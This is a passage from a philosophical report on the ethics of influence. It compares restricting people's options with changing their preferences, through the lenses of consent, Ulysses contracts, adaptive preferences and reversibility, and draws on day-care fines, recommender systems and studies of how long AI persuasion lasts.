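A field experiment suggests that even a small change in the price of an option can alter how people think about it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract didn't specify any consequence for lateness.

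After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. A babysitter would have charged about that much for 30 to 40 minutes. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explaining why. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre each week:

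| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The six centres had about 34 children each, so if every child needed one pick-up a day, five days a week, about 5 percent of pick-ups were late before the fine, 10 percent during it and 11 percent afterwards. The fine also made parents slightly harder to predict. The best guess for any one pick-up was still that the parent would be on time, but that guess was right about 89 percent of the time after the fine ended, compared with 95 percent before it began.

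Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data can't refute either. In one, parents didn't know before the fine whether the manager might do something drastic, such as expelling a child whose parents were often late. When she responded with a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do. Cancelling the fine gave them no reason to think she had become stricter, so they kept coming late.

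The other explanation is a change in social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher who waited as generous and thought they shouldn't abuse that patience. The fine turned the extra time into a service that parents could buy as often as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal. They find some support in another experiment, in which people who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who had heard nothing about payment for answers.

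The first explanation involves only beliefs. The norm explanation comes closer to a change in preferences, since parents lost one of their reasons for wanting to be on time. But they may have cared as much as ever about not exploiting a kind teacher, and stopped thinking that being late was exploitative.

### Doubts about the day-care study

The economist Ariel Rubinstein, who worked with Arad on the study of hard and soft policies, doubted that the experiment happened as described. In excerpts on the economics website Econlib, he complains that nobody checked the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Nick Brown finds it suspicious that the number of children in each centre apparently never changed. A commenter replies that the paper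 gives only one figure per centre, which may be the number enrolled. That seems a reasonable answer to Brown, but it doesn't address Rubinstein's complaint about the records.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose again under a fine of the same size, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. They also recorded lateness by family and found that the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most, so a manager with these records could have guessed fairly well who would be late next. The fine seems to have removed a restraint on parents who already found lateness convenient, more than it gave punctual parents a taste for it.

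Fines don't always have this effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studies the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and told them about the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. Parents couldn't conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen, so the result fits Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation. It also fits the second, because the town kept reminding parents that lateness was inconsiderate. The study compares one year with the next, so something else may also have changed.

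A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence about norms. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Adding a small or a larger fine, payable to the partner, did not change average performance, but it made people who generally care about others less likely to do the task and more self-interested people more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others became more likely to keep the agreement. They seem to have treated a payment to the partner as compensation that entitled them to break the agreement.

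### Whether the distinction survives

Restricting options and changing preferences differ in what the influencer changes directly, even though a price can change how people see an option and a locked door can change whether they want to go through it. A guard's lock keeps a prisoner in on the first night, however much he wants to leave. If he later stops wanting to, the guard's job becomes easier, but the lock didn't depend on that change. Someone who leaves the door open and tries to persuade him that he likes the cell will fail unless his preferences change. The day-care managers raised the price of being late, so the fine counts as narrowing options, or at least as an attempt to, whatever it did to the parents' norms.

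Recommender systems are harder to classify because a single change can both restrict people's options and change their preferences. Moving crime films to the top of the page makes other films harder to come across tonight, which will affect what Ben watches even if his tastes never change. If the crime films stay there for a year and he comes to prefer them, the service has changed his preferences as well.

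Changes in preferences can also restrict options. If most of a service's viewers come to want crime films, its managers may stop paying for documentaries. Viewers whose tastes never changed will then have fewer documentaries to choose from, although nobody set out to restrict their options.

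## Consent: who can agree to a restriction, and who to a change of preference

Nobody asked those viewers whether they would give up their documentaries. The managers could easily have listed the titles and let each viewer say yes or no. Asking the other viewers whether they agreed to start preferring crime films would have been harder, because beforehand they would have had to judge a taste they didn't yet have, and afterwards they would probably have approved of it.

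Consent matters because it can make permissible what would otherwise be a serious wrong, such as operating on a patient. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains this by the value of autonomy, which has two parts. People have sovereignty over a decision if they have the last word on it, and what Enoch calls non-alienation if the decision follows from their own values and deep commitments. The two usually go together, but a person can have the last word on a decision that expresses values somebody else instilled.

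### The usual conditions

Philosophers widely accept that valid consent must be informed and uncoerced. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) argues that it must also be revocable, at least when it concerns a person's body and the stakes are high.

A restriction on options can meet all three conditions. Suppose the service offers Ana a discount for accepting the two-film menu. She can see which films she will lose. Nobody is forcing her, provided she could comfortably pay the full price. If she changes her mind, the service can bring the films back. Her tastes also stay the same between accepting the offer and sitting down to watch, unless losing the films changes what she wants, as with Elster's fox. If she later complains about the menu, she will be judging it by the standards she used when she agreed to it.

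Suppose the service offers Ben a discount for letting it make him fonder of crime films. He is as free to refuse as Ana is, and the service can tell him exactly what it plans to promote. But he can only guess what it will be like to have the new taste. If he withdraws his consent after six months, the service can stop promoting crime films, but he may go on liking them. He may also not want to withdraw, because he now judges the arrangement by the taste it gave him.

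### Ulysses contracts

Restrictions are harder to judge when people accept them because they expect their preferences to change. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who at 1 p.m. would like to spend five minutes on social media. They would rather not log on at all than stay for thirty minutes, but they know that by 1:05 they will want the full thirty, and that by 1:31 they will regret it. So at 12:59 they install an app that logs them off after five minutes. Their preferences change in the six minutes between agreeing to the limit and reaching it. Pettigrew points out that the app takes away the option the later self would choose. This reduces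 autonomy if autonomy belongs to each of these selves, but if it belongs to the whole person, the app may be part of how they run their life.

Sun's main example comes from a video that went viral in 2013. Jessica was going to swing into a canyon on a rope, a drop of about a hundred metres, and earlier that day she had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she was terrified and repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent.

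One of Sun's two arguments is about information. You may know everything about a dress and still not know enough to promise to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year, because you don't know how your body or taste will change. Similarly, Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swings without learning how frightened she would be. Sun concludes that her consent was valid until she revoked it, but that she didn't know enough to make it irrevocable.

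In the other argument, Sun says that consent protects bodily integrity as well as our considered decisions. Bodily integrity concerns how people experience their bodies at a particular moment. If consent protected only considered decisions, a calm agreement could override a panicked refusal. Protecting bodily integrity would also explain why a young child's refusal to let someone touch them matters, although the child can't yet make autonomous decisions, and why it is wrong to use a refusal that a patient with dementia signed years ago to withhold treatment the patient now wants.

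In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) argues that people should be able to revoke consent, because they learn things and sometimes agree to things foolishly. Dougherty adds that letting a present refusal override past consent leads to fewer mistakes than treating the first consent as binding, like a promise, because anyone can ask a person what they want now, but two people may remember last night's conversation in a bar differently. Dougherty makes an exception for some contracts, such as leases, where the terms are in writing and the other side relies on them.

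People can still bind themselves when their consent is revocable. In Dougherty's example, Alfred wants a pierced ear but always loses his nerve. He can promise to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he backs out, which makes refusing less attractive but still possible. If the penalty raises the chance that he goes through with the piercing from 60 to 90 percent, his friend can plan the afternoon around him, but must still stop if he says no. A Ulysses contract with no way out would make Alfred's afternoon more predictable, but only by allowing his friend to ignore his refusal.

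The disagreement is sharpest over people who aren't thinking clearly. Dougherty thinks the sailors may ignore Odysseus if the song drives him mad, and that a surgeon may carry on if a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs for it to stop. Sun disagrees about the surgeon, because fear and pain are good reasons to withdraw consent and wrongly stopping is usually less serious than wrongly continuing. Sun accepts that a family may commit a suicidal relative to hospital, even if the relative pleads not to go. But Sun thinks the family would be overriding a genuine refusal for the relative's safety, and that it is fitting for them to feel guilty.

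Dougherty also discusses a case invented by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the song of "Subtle Sirens" leaves Odysseus sane but makes him want to spend his life listening to it. Dougherty thinks sailors who keep him tied up are kidnapping him, but the audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep him bound. The majority may have felt that a wish produced by a song isn't really his. If so, they were judging his refusal by where the preference came from, which is also the difficulty with Ben.

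Sun's argument doesn't cover the social media app, which concerns neither the body nor anything very serious. A user who can't get past a five-minute limit until tomorrow has lost little, and most people would accept that as the point of the app. The argument is much stronger against a contract that lets a clinic hold someone for a month whatever they say.

### Agreeing before the change

Perhaps Ben's agreement is enough if he gives it before the service starts work on him. The main difficulty with this idea is the problem of transformative experience, which the philosopher L. A. Paul made famous. An experience is epistemically transformative if it gives people knowledge they can get only by having it (Akhlaghi 2022, *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*). It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences, values and desires. A transformative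 experience is both. Paul's central case is having a child, which often reshapes people's preferences and life goals around the child, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

Paul's more fanciful example is the choice to become a vampire. According to a review of Paul's *Transformative Experience* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the argument is that to choose rationally, you would need to know how much you would value being a vampire. That requires knowing what it is like to be one, which only vampires know.

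If this is right, prior consent to a large change in preferences can't be fully informed. But most changes in taste are much smaller. Ben has already seen crime films and knows people who love them, so he has a fair idea of what he is agreeing to. People also don't always need to picture the result. A patient considering therapy with psychedelic drugs, which can change people's outlook and values, may be unable to imagine life afterwards but still know that life is miserable now and that the treatment has helped others. That seems enough to agree to the risk, because it gives the patient a strong reason by their present standards. Someone who opens a video app to pass the time usually has no comparable reason to risk a change in their values.

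There may be another way to consent without foresight. Akhlaghi holds that people have a right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become. The right is valuable because people make themselves by exercising it, so it is stronger for a choice about university than for one about a first cheeseburger. On this view, a person deciding whether to become a parent can choose well without predicting the outcome, as long as they know they are choosing to find out. The same could apply to someone who knowingly joins a monastery or moves abroad, but not to users whose tastes a feed changes over several years without their ever facing a decision.

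### Approval afterwards

If people can't judge a new preference until they have it, perhaps we should ask for their consent then. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) argues that agreement after the fact can make an action permissible in the same way as agreement beforehand. For Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper before asking permission. Chwang had no wish to see it cited but didn't mind, and told the student so.

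Being glad about the result of an act is different from not minding the act. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad about the result and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag. So Jessica's gladness doesn't settle whether she consented afterwards, even if Chwang is right about subsequent consent.

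Chwang answers most objections to relying on later approval by showing that prior consent has the same problems. One objection is that a person might be struck by lightning before they can approve of what someone did to them. But someone might also trick a surgeon into thinking a patient has agreed to an operation. If we judge surgeons by what they could reasonably expect, we should judge people who rely on later approval in the same way. Critics also ask what happens if someone approves, then regrets, then approves again. Chwang replies that people change their minds just as often before an operation.

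Sun finds Chwang's view implausible. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves the result. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged the patient, even though the patient may reasonably be pleased with the new nose.

Brainwashing is a harder case for Chwang. A mad scientist could do whatever they liked to people and then make them approve of it. Chwang replies that a person's opinion from before the brainwashing should count for more. But this doesn't help with children, who may have no earlier opinion. Children raised in a cult may grow up to approve of their upbringing, as most children of ordinary parents do. Chwang answers that some causes of approval are legitimate and others aren't, and that brainwashing is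 illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning. Chwang admits to leaving this distinction vague.

The comparison between later approval and prior consent works better for restrictions than for changes of preference. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone seizes a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. When the man learns about the bridge, he will probably not mind. His approval is good evidence because it comes from a wish to stay alive, which he had before anyone touched him. In Ben's case, the promotion that needs his approval also produced that approval. The scientist who brainwashes people into agreeing beforehand also produces their consent, but prior consent rarely comes about that way. When someone sets out to change a preference and succeeds, we should expect approval afterwards.

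Telling people how they were influenced doesn't always protect their autonomy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man determined to remain childless to adopt. He comes to love the child more than anything. When the government reveals its methods, he says he is happy that it used them. The nudge passes the test, although it hardly seems compatible with his autonomy. By Colburn's definition, it might not count as covert influence, because he keeps his new preference after learning how he acquired it.

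### Asking how people want to change

Meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, offer a third possibility. If Maya would let her friends change her tastes but wouldn't let a company do so, and the service respects that wish, it seems to have her permission for some changes but not others.

Meta-preferences can change along with the preferences they are about. Pettigrew notes that new parents usually come to prefer having a parent's preferences. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a strict religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are unavailable. He then comes to prefer being someone with that preference, because the community also limits what sort of person he can be. If asked about his meta-preferences, he would only repeat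 the answer that the community taught him.

It is also unclear why meta-preferences should take priority over the preferences they concern. If Maya enjoys a film and wishes she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by giving up either the film or the wish.

The service could avoid the first of these problems by asking Maya about her meta-preferences before it starts influencing her. This is a kind of prior consent, but unlike Ben, Maya doesn't have to foresee what she will come to like. She only has to say which methods of influence she accepts, such as reviews and recommendations from friends, and which she rejects, such as hidden experiments on her mood. Most adults know enough about being persuaded, flattered and misled to answer that. She may still change her mind later, and the service would then have to work out whether it had caused the change.

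### A test that manipulation can pass

Kanwal and Tran build meta-preferences into the design of AI systems, as limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. One of these limits is "reflective endorsement". In simplified notation, it allows the system to follow a policy only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ (tau) is everything that happens between the person and the system, and θ_T (theta) is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative. ε (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

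The condition is sensible for some purposes, such as counting against an app that gives people what they want each minute but leaves them regretting the whole evening. But it judges the past by preferences that the system may have produced. Suppose Maya rates an evening of documentaries 8 out of 10 and an evening of crime dramas 4. A service shows her crime dramas for a year to try to change her tastes. We can measure her dissatisfaction by how much higher she rates the documentaries she missed than the crime dramas, counting it as zero if she rates the documentaries lower.

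| Result after a year | Rating of crime | Rating of documentaries | Dissatisfaction per evening | Change in rating of crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The influence fails | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| It partly works | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| It works completely | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

If the designers tolerate a dissatisfaction of 1, the condition rules out the failed and half-successful attempts and allows the completely successful one. A company that followed only this condition could satisfy it by getting better at manipulation.

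Kanwal and Tran also propose "bounded influence", which caps how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. If Maya's rating of crime would otherwise have stayed at 4, a cap of 3 points would rule out the complete success. Another condition is that the system mustn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, although repeated exposure can change someone's tastes without telling them anything false. Kanwal and Tran also mention judging a person's experience from several moments instead of only the last, which would help if some of those moments came before the influence took hold.

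Bounded influence has its own problem, because the result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Ashton and Franklin's objection to penalising shifts also applies to a cap on distance from the baseline, because the cap would stop Maya from learning to love opera just as it would stop the service from hooking her on crime dramas.

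### Consent and injustice

Enoch proposes judging a preference by what caused it. One of the main examples is a woman in a conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She may prefer this arrangement, want to prefer it, and have no desire to rebel. On theories that equate autonomy with inner harmony, she is fully autonomous. Enoch thinks her case is worse than that of a woman with doubts, because the oppression has gone deeper.

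Enoch concludes that preferences are less than fully autonomous, "even if endorsed", if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights shaped them in the appropriate way. Her autonomy doesn't depend on whether her preference is bad in itself. A person might choose the same sacrifice out of love in a society that didn't expect it, and Enoch would see no failure of autonomy. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still lack autonomy.

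The words "in the appropriate way" exclude flukes. If someone kidnaps you and locks you in a room with a piano, you may develop a lasting love of playing it. The kidnapping caused that love, but the injustice of the kidnapping had little to do with it. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. Enoch allows that people can make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it.

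On this account, the hungry woman's consent lacks non-alienation, but she keeps her sovereignty. Overruling her for her own good therefore takes away the part of her autonomy she still has. Enoch also distinguishes her from a woman who picks the best of the bad options an unjust society leaves her. That woman's preferences may be entirely her own, and removing her best option would only make things worse.

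One of Pettigrew's two objections is a counterexample. A gay man in a homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone, but he can't defeat this oppression by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time, collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Injustice directly caused his new preference, but it would be odd to call his choices non-autonomous. Enoch might reply that the man has made the preference his own. That is plausible, but his choices would then be autonomous because of how he came to value the work, rather than because of the absence of injustice.

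The other objection is that the criterion may be circular. Suppose a society raises women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-interested, then gives both roles they enjoy. Whether the society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether those preferences are adaptive in a bad way, but according to Enoch, that depends on whether the society is unjust.

The same circularity arises with a recommender. Suppose a service changes Ben's tastes and he then agrees to let it continue. On Enoch's criterion, his agreement is defective if the service violated his rights when it changed his tastes. But whether it violated his rights may depend on whether he validly agreed. Enoch accepts that the injustice must be something other than the loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. The criterion therefore gives a clear answer only if the service did some separate wrong, such as lying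 to him about what it was doing.

### How the preference formed

Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, looks instead at how pressure became a preference. Pettigrew's summary for the Blog of the APA begins with a host who offers a guest an ornament. The host sincerely wants others to have whatever they want, but only because the host's family punished any sign of selfishness. People in this position may come to want what others demand of them because if they only pretended, they might slip up and be punished. In another case, a patient agrees to risky surgery because everything in the patient's society, from films to school lessons, teaches that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew thinks that neither the host's consent nor the patient's is fully effective.

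Holt's case is different. Holt never wanted children, but has one to escape social stigma and a partner's pressure. Caring for the child takes up Holt's attention, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive come to seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew compares Holt to the philosopher Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar until she reflects more carefully and finds her "refreshingly simple". If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though the pressure behind the first child was unjust.

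Pettigrew attributes the difference to how much agency each mechanism leaves people. Threats of punishment leave them little freedom to decide what to prefer. A society that offers only one view may leave them that freedom, but it withholds the other ways of thinking they would need to use it. Close contact with a child, even if unwanted at first, leaves Holt free to decide what to make of it.

This seems a better guide than Enoch's criterion because it can explain the activist, who came to value collective work by doing it. But it doesn't justify how someone was treated before their preferences changed. Holt's new preferences can support consent to a second child, but they don't make it acceptable that others pressured Holt into having the first. Similarly, the patient who loves his new nose can validly agree to more cosmetic surgery, but that doesn't excuse the surgeon who ignored his earlier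 refusal.

### Three ways to love crime dramas

Pettigrew's account is about unjust social pressure. A feed that promotes crime dramas may involve no injustice, but the same mechanisms can operate in a recommender. Suppose Maya agrees to a feed of only crime dramas, and consider how she came to want it.

She may have watched a good series, noticed how the writers plant their clues, and found that she liked this more than documentaries, which were still easy to find. Her preference then comes from paying attention to the series itself, and her agreement should count. Or the service may have stopped showing her documentaries, until she concluded that hardly anyone makes good ones any more. In that case she agrees without knowing what she is giving up. Or the service may show her colleagues what she watches, and they may mock anyone who doesn't watch crime dramas. If she came to love crime dramas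 because that was safer than pretending to, her agreement should count for much less.

In all three cases Maya might watch crime dramas nine evenings out of ten, so a forecaster could predict her viewing equally well in each. The managers couldn't tell from her viewing history which case was hers. They would have to look at their own design, including what the feed hid from her and what social penalty she faced for watching something else. They could also show her a varied page for a month before asking for her consent, so she would at least have something to compare.

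Much of what recommenders do is harder to classify. Someone who comes to like a song after hearing it five times in the background hasn't been threatened or deprived of alternatives, but hasn't paid much attention either. A feed can also direct the attention it attracts. A viewer who sees only the most gripping minute of every crime drama may be paying attention to the editing rather than the drama. In Murdoch's example, the mother-in-law was trying to see the younger woman fairly, and a service that chooses each clip to keep people watching doesn't help them see things fairly.

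### Teachers and friends

A defender of recommenders can reply that nearly everyone who matters to us changes our preferences without asking, so always requiring prior consent would make most education and friendship illegitimate. Children don't agree in advance to learn patience, and few people ask a new friend's permission before taking them to a jazz club. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies have treated some of this influence as a duty since Aristotle, who argued that moral education should shape desire through habit.

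This is a good argument against requiring prior consent for every influence, but a weaker defence of any particular recommender. Children have to get their first preferences from somebody and can't yet consent to anything very complicated. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Chwang quotes, described parental authority as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. But an adult who signs up for a video service already has preferences and can answer a question about them.

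Good teachers and friends also tend to use the mechanisms that Pettigrew's account favours. A music teacher gets a pupil to listen closely to a symphony, and the pupil can still decide it is boring. A friend who loves jazz usually can't stop you from hearing anything else. When teachers rely on humiliation or friends threaten to leave, most people think something has gone wrong, even if the pupil ends up loving music.

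Akhlaghi would hold friends to a stricter standard than this. In one example, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job to become a schoolteacher, and his close friend Shireen considers trying to stop him. Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference, because good arguments can respect Siavash as a reasoner and still fail to leave the decision to him. Shireen may interfere only if something outweighs his right to find out who he would become. This seems too strict for ordinary conversation, since many people making such a choice want to hear their friends' objections. But it is a reasonable warning to a friend who won't let the subject drop, and it applies even more to a company that can raise the subject four hundred times a day.

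## Reversibility: what happens when the influence stops

When a company stops influencing people, they may not go back to how they were. The reversibility test compares their later behaviour with what it would have been without the influence, rather than with their earlier behaviour, because people change anyway. For example, a viewer who joined a video service at 15 and left at 25 would probably have developed different tastes by then even without the service.

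### Who can undo it, and who would want to

The test combines three questions. Can the influencer undo the change? Can the affected person undo it alone? Would that person still want to?

The service can put Ana's missing films back the same evening, and she then chooses as she did before. She can't restore them herself, though she may be able to switch to a rival service. She still wants the films unless, like Elster's fox, she has stopped wanting what she can't have.

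The service can't delete Ben's taste for crime films, but it could promote the other three films until their weights had also risen sixfold. His weights would go from 24:3:2:1 to 24:18:12:6, which has the same proportions as the original 4:3:2:1, so he would choose among the films as he did originally. He might watch more of them, though. If switching the television off has a weight of 2, he would do that on 3 percent of evenings, down from 17 percent originally. Ben could also try to change back on his own, by cancelling his subscription or making himself watch documentaries, but he likes crime films now and has little reason to try.

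| Change | Can the service undo it? | Can the viewer undo it alone? | Would the viewer want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's two-film menu | Yes, by restoring the films | Only by going elsewhere | Yes |
| Ben's taste for crime films | Mostly, by promoting other films | Probably, with some effort | Probably not |
| Documentaries nobody made because the service stopped buying them | No | No | Yes, if they knew |

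Because Ben is reluctant to go back, a way out protects him less than it protects Ana. A button that resets the feed is useful to people who are unhappy with how the feed has changed them, and successful influence on preferences leaves few such people. Ben's reluctance doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the teacher who once wanted to be a doctor doesn't want to go back either.

### When the old options return

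Hurricanes provide a good test of what happens when options disappear and come back. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) studied American households that stocked up on bottled water before a storm. Demand rose so sharply that shops probably ran out of popular brands, and many households switched brands. The study followed 15,838 affected households through 14 hurricanes, from 25 weeks before each storm to 25 weeks after it, and compared them with 31,676 households elsewhere. Immediately after the storms, people went back to their earlier buying patterns.

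Levine and Seiler also tried the usual method, which relies mostly on price changes, and it suggested that buying a brand once does make people more likely to buy it again. They trust the hurricane results more, because a shop that discounts a brand may also advertise it or give it a better shelf, and those advantages can outlast the discount. This seems right, but most of their shoppers missed their usual brand on only one trip. Levine and Seiler cite a study of an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and kept the beers out of shops for several weeks. Both brands had lower market shares after they returned, while smaller brands had gained.

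Living with a particular set of options for decades can affect people's choices for decades after those options change. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) combined the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households with a survey of where people had lived. They compared purchases of the two leading brands in each of 238 product categories, because the more popular brand often differs by state. When people moved to another state, about 60 percent of the gap between their old state's buying habits and the new state's closed at once. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and some of it was still detectable after 50.

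Suppose the leading brand accounts for 80 percent of purchases in the old state and 50 percent in the new one. Its share of a typical mover's purchases would drop to 62 percent on arrival and still be above 56 percent twenty years later. The immediate 18-point drop comes from the new shops, with their different prices, stock and advertising. The other 12 points of the difference between the states come from what Bronnenberg and colleagues call "brand preferences", which include what people have learned about the products as well as their tastes.

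Many attempts to change what people buy wear off quickly. Bronnenberg and colleagues note that studies of advertising often find no effect, and that any effects they find fade within a few weeks to about six months. A company that wants a lasting change in taste may therefore need years of repetition, which is easier for a service people use every day than for a company that relies on thirty-second commercials.

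### When nobody uses the restored menu

Restoring an option doesn't help people who no longer look for it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the government's blocks on many foreign news sites. Nearly half of these students never used the tools, and hardly any of the others spent time on the blocked news sites.

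For four months, some of the students with the tools also received incentives to visit those sites. After the incentives ended, students were still spending 435 percent more time on foreign news. The increase was from a very low starting point, but about 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that fear of the government probably hadn't kept students away. The students had underestimated how valuable the news would be, and they came to trust the foreign outlets more after reading them.

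Some effects of the censorship therefore lasted after it was removed, although much of the effect was on beliefs. The incentive also had a lasting effect, as did the day-care fine, after which parents still arrived later than they had before it. On a strict reading, the students' new reading habits fail the reversibility test because their behaviour didn't go back. Most people would be glad that these habits lasted, which is a reason to ask what the affected people want as well as whether their behaviour goes back.

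Defaults have a similar problem. If a firm stops automatically enrolling new employees in a pension plan, those already enrolled stay in it unless they act, and the inertia that made the default effective makes them less likely to do so. To undo the default's effects, the firm would have to take everyone out or ask each person to choose again. Employees can usually leave on their own, as many in the study by Choi and colleagues did when they refused the automatic increases, but past contributions may be hard to withdraw.

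### What nobody can put back

Some lost options can't come back even if everyone wants them to. If a large bookshop drives a smaller one out of business and then raises its prices, complaints from the town won't be enough to reopen the small shop, because the owner may have retired and the building may have become flats. The viewers who lost their documentaries are in a similar position if the film-makers have gone into other work.

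People can also lose the skills that an option requires. If a hospital bars a surgeon from operating for ten years, it can restore access to the theatre in an afternoon, but it can't restore the lost practice. In this report's terms, the surgeon regains the option but not the effective option. A missed deadline is even harder to reverse. If officials wrongly remove someone from the electoral roll and add the name back a week later, the election may already be over.

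In these cases, restricting someone's options has more lasting effects than changing their preferences, which is the reverse of the usual comparison. A month of advertising that makes someone fonder of a fizzy drink will probably do less permanent damage than a day's delay to a university application. So a regulator who assumed that restrictions are always reversible and preference changes are always permanent would often be wrong.

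### How long persuasion lasts

Recent experiments with AI show how quickly a change of opinion can fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers compared these conversations with a chat about a neutral topic. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months later (median 10), they contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people rated their attitudes once more.

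| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) | 5% |

In a fourth study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect from either.

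After shorter intervals, more of the effect remains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the change from conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If about 60 percent of the remaining change disappeared every month, about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts much longer.

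Two experiments with a follow-up after two weeks found more persistence. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to an AI that argued either for following moral rules or for producing the best consequences. The shift towards rules had partly faded after two weeks, but people still favoured rules more than they had at the start. The shift towards consequences didn't change significantly over those two weeks. The researchers suggest that persistence may depend on the moral principle, but each group had only about 60 people, and finding a significant change in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

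The other experiment, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), used conversations with an AI to make 400 participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately and after 14 days. But the confidence interval for the change over that period is about −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half. Two weeks is also a short time, and the attitudes in the political experiments might have looked fairly durable if the researchers had stopped measuring then.

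These results are about attitudes, which are partly beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, so the effects may have faded partly because people forgot what they had heard. Ben's taste for crime dramas could last longer because each one he watches reinforces it.

The experiments also measured what happens after very few conversations, but a company can keep talking to someone. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points to a person's agreement, and 40 percent of the accumulated change survives until the next month. The change would eventually swing between about 7 points just before each conversation and 17 just after it. It would fade if the conversations stopped, but would persist for as long as the company continued them.

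### Turning off the feed, or leaving

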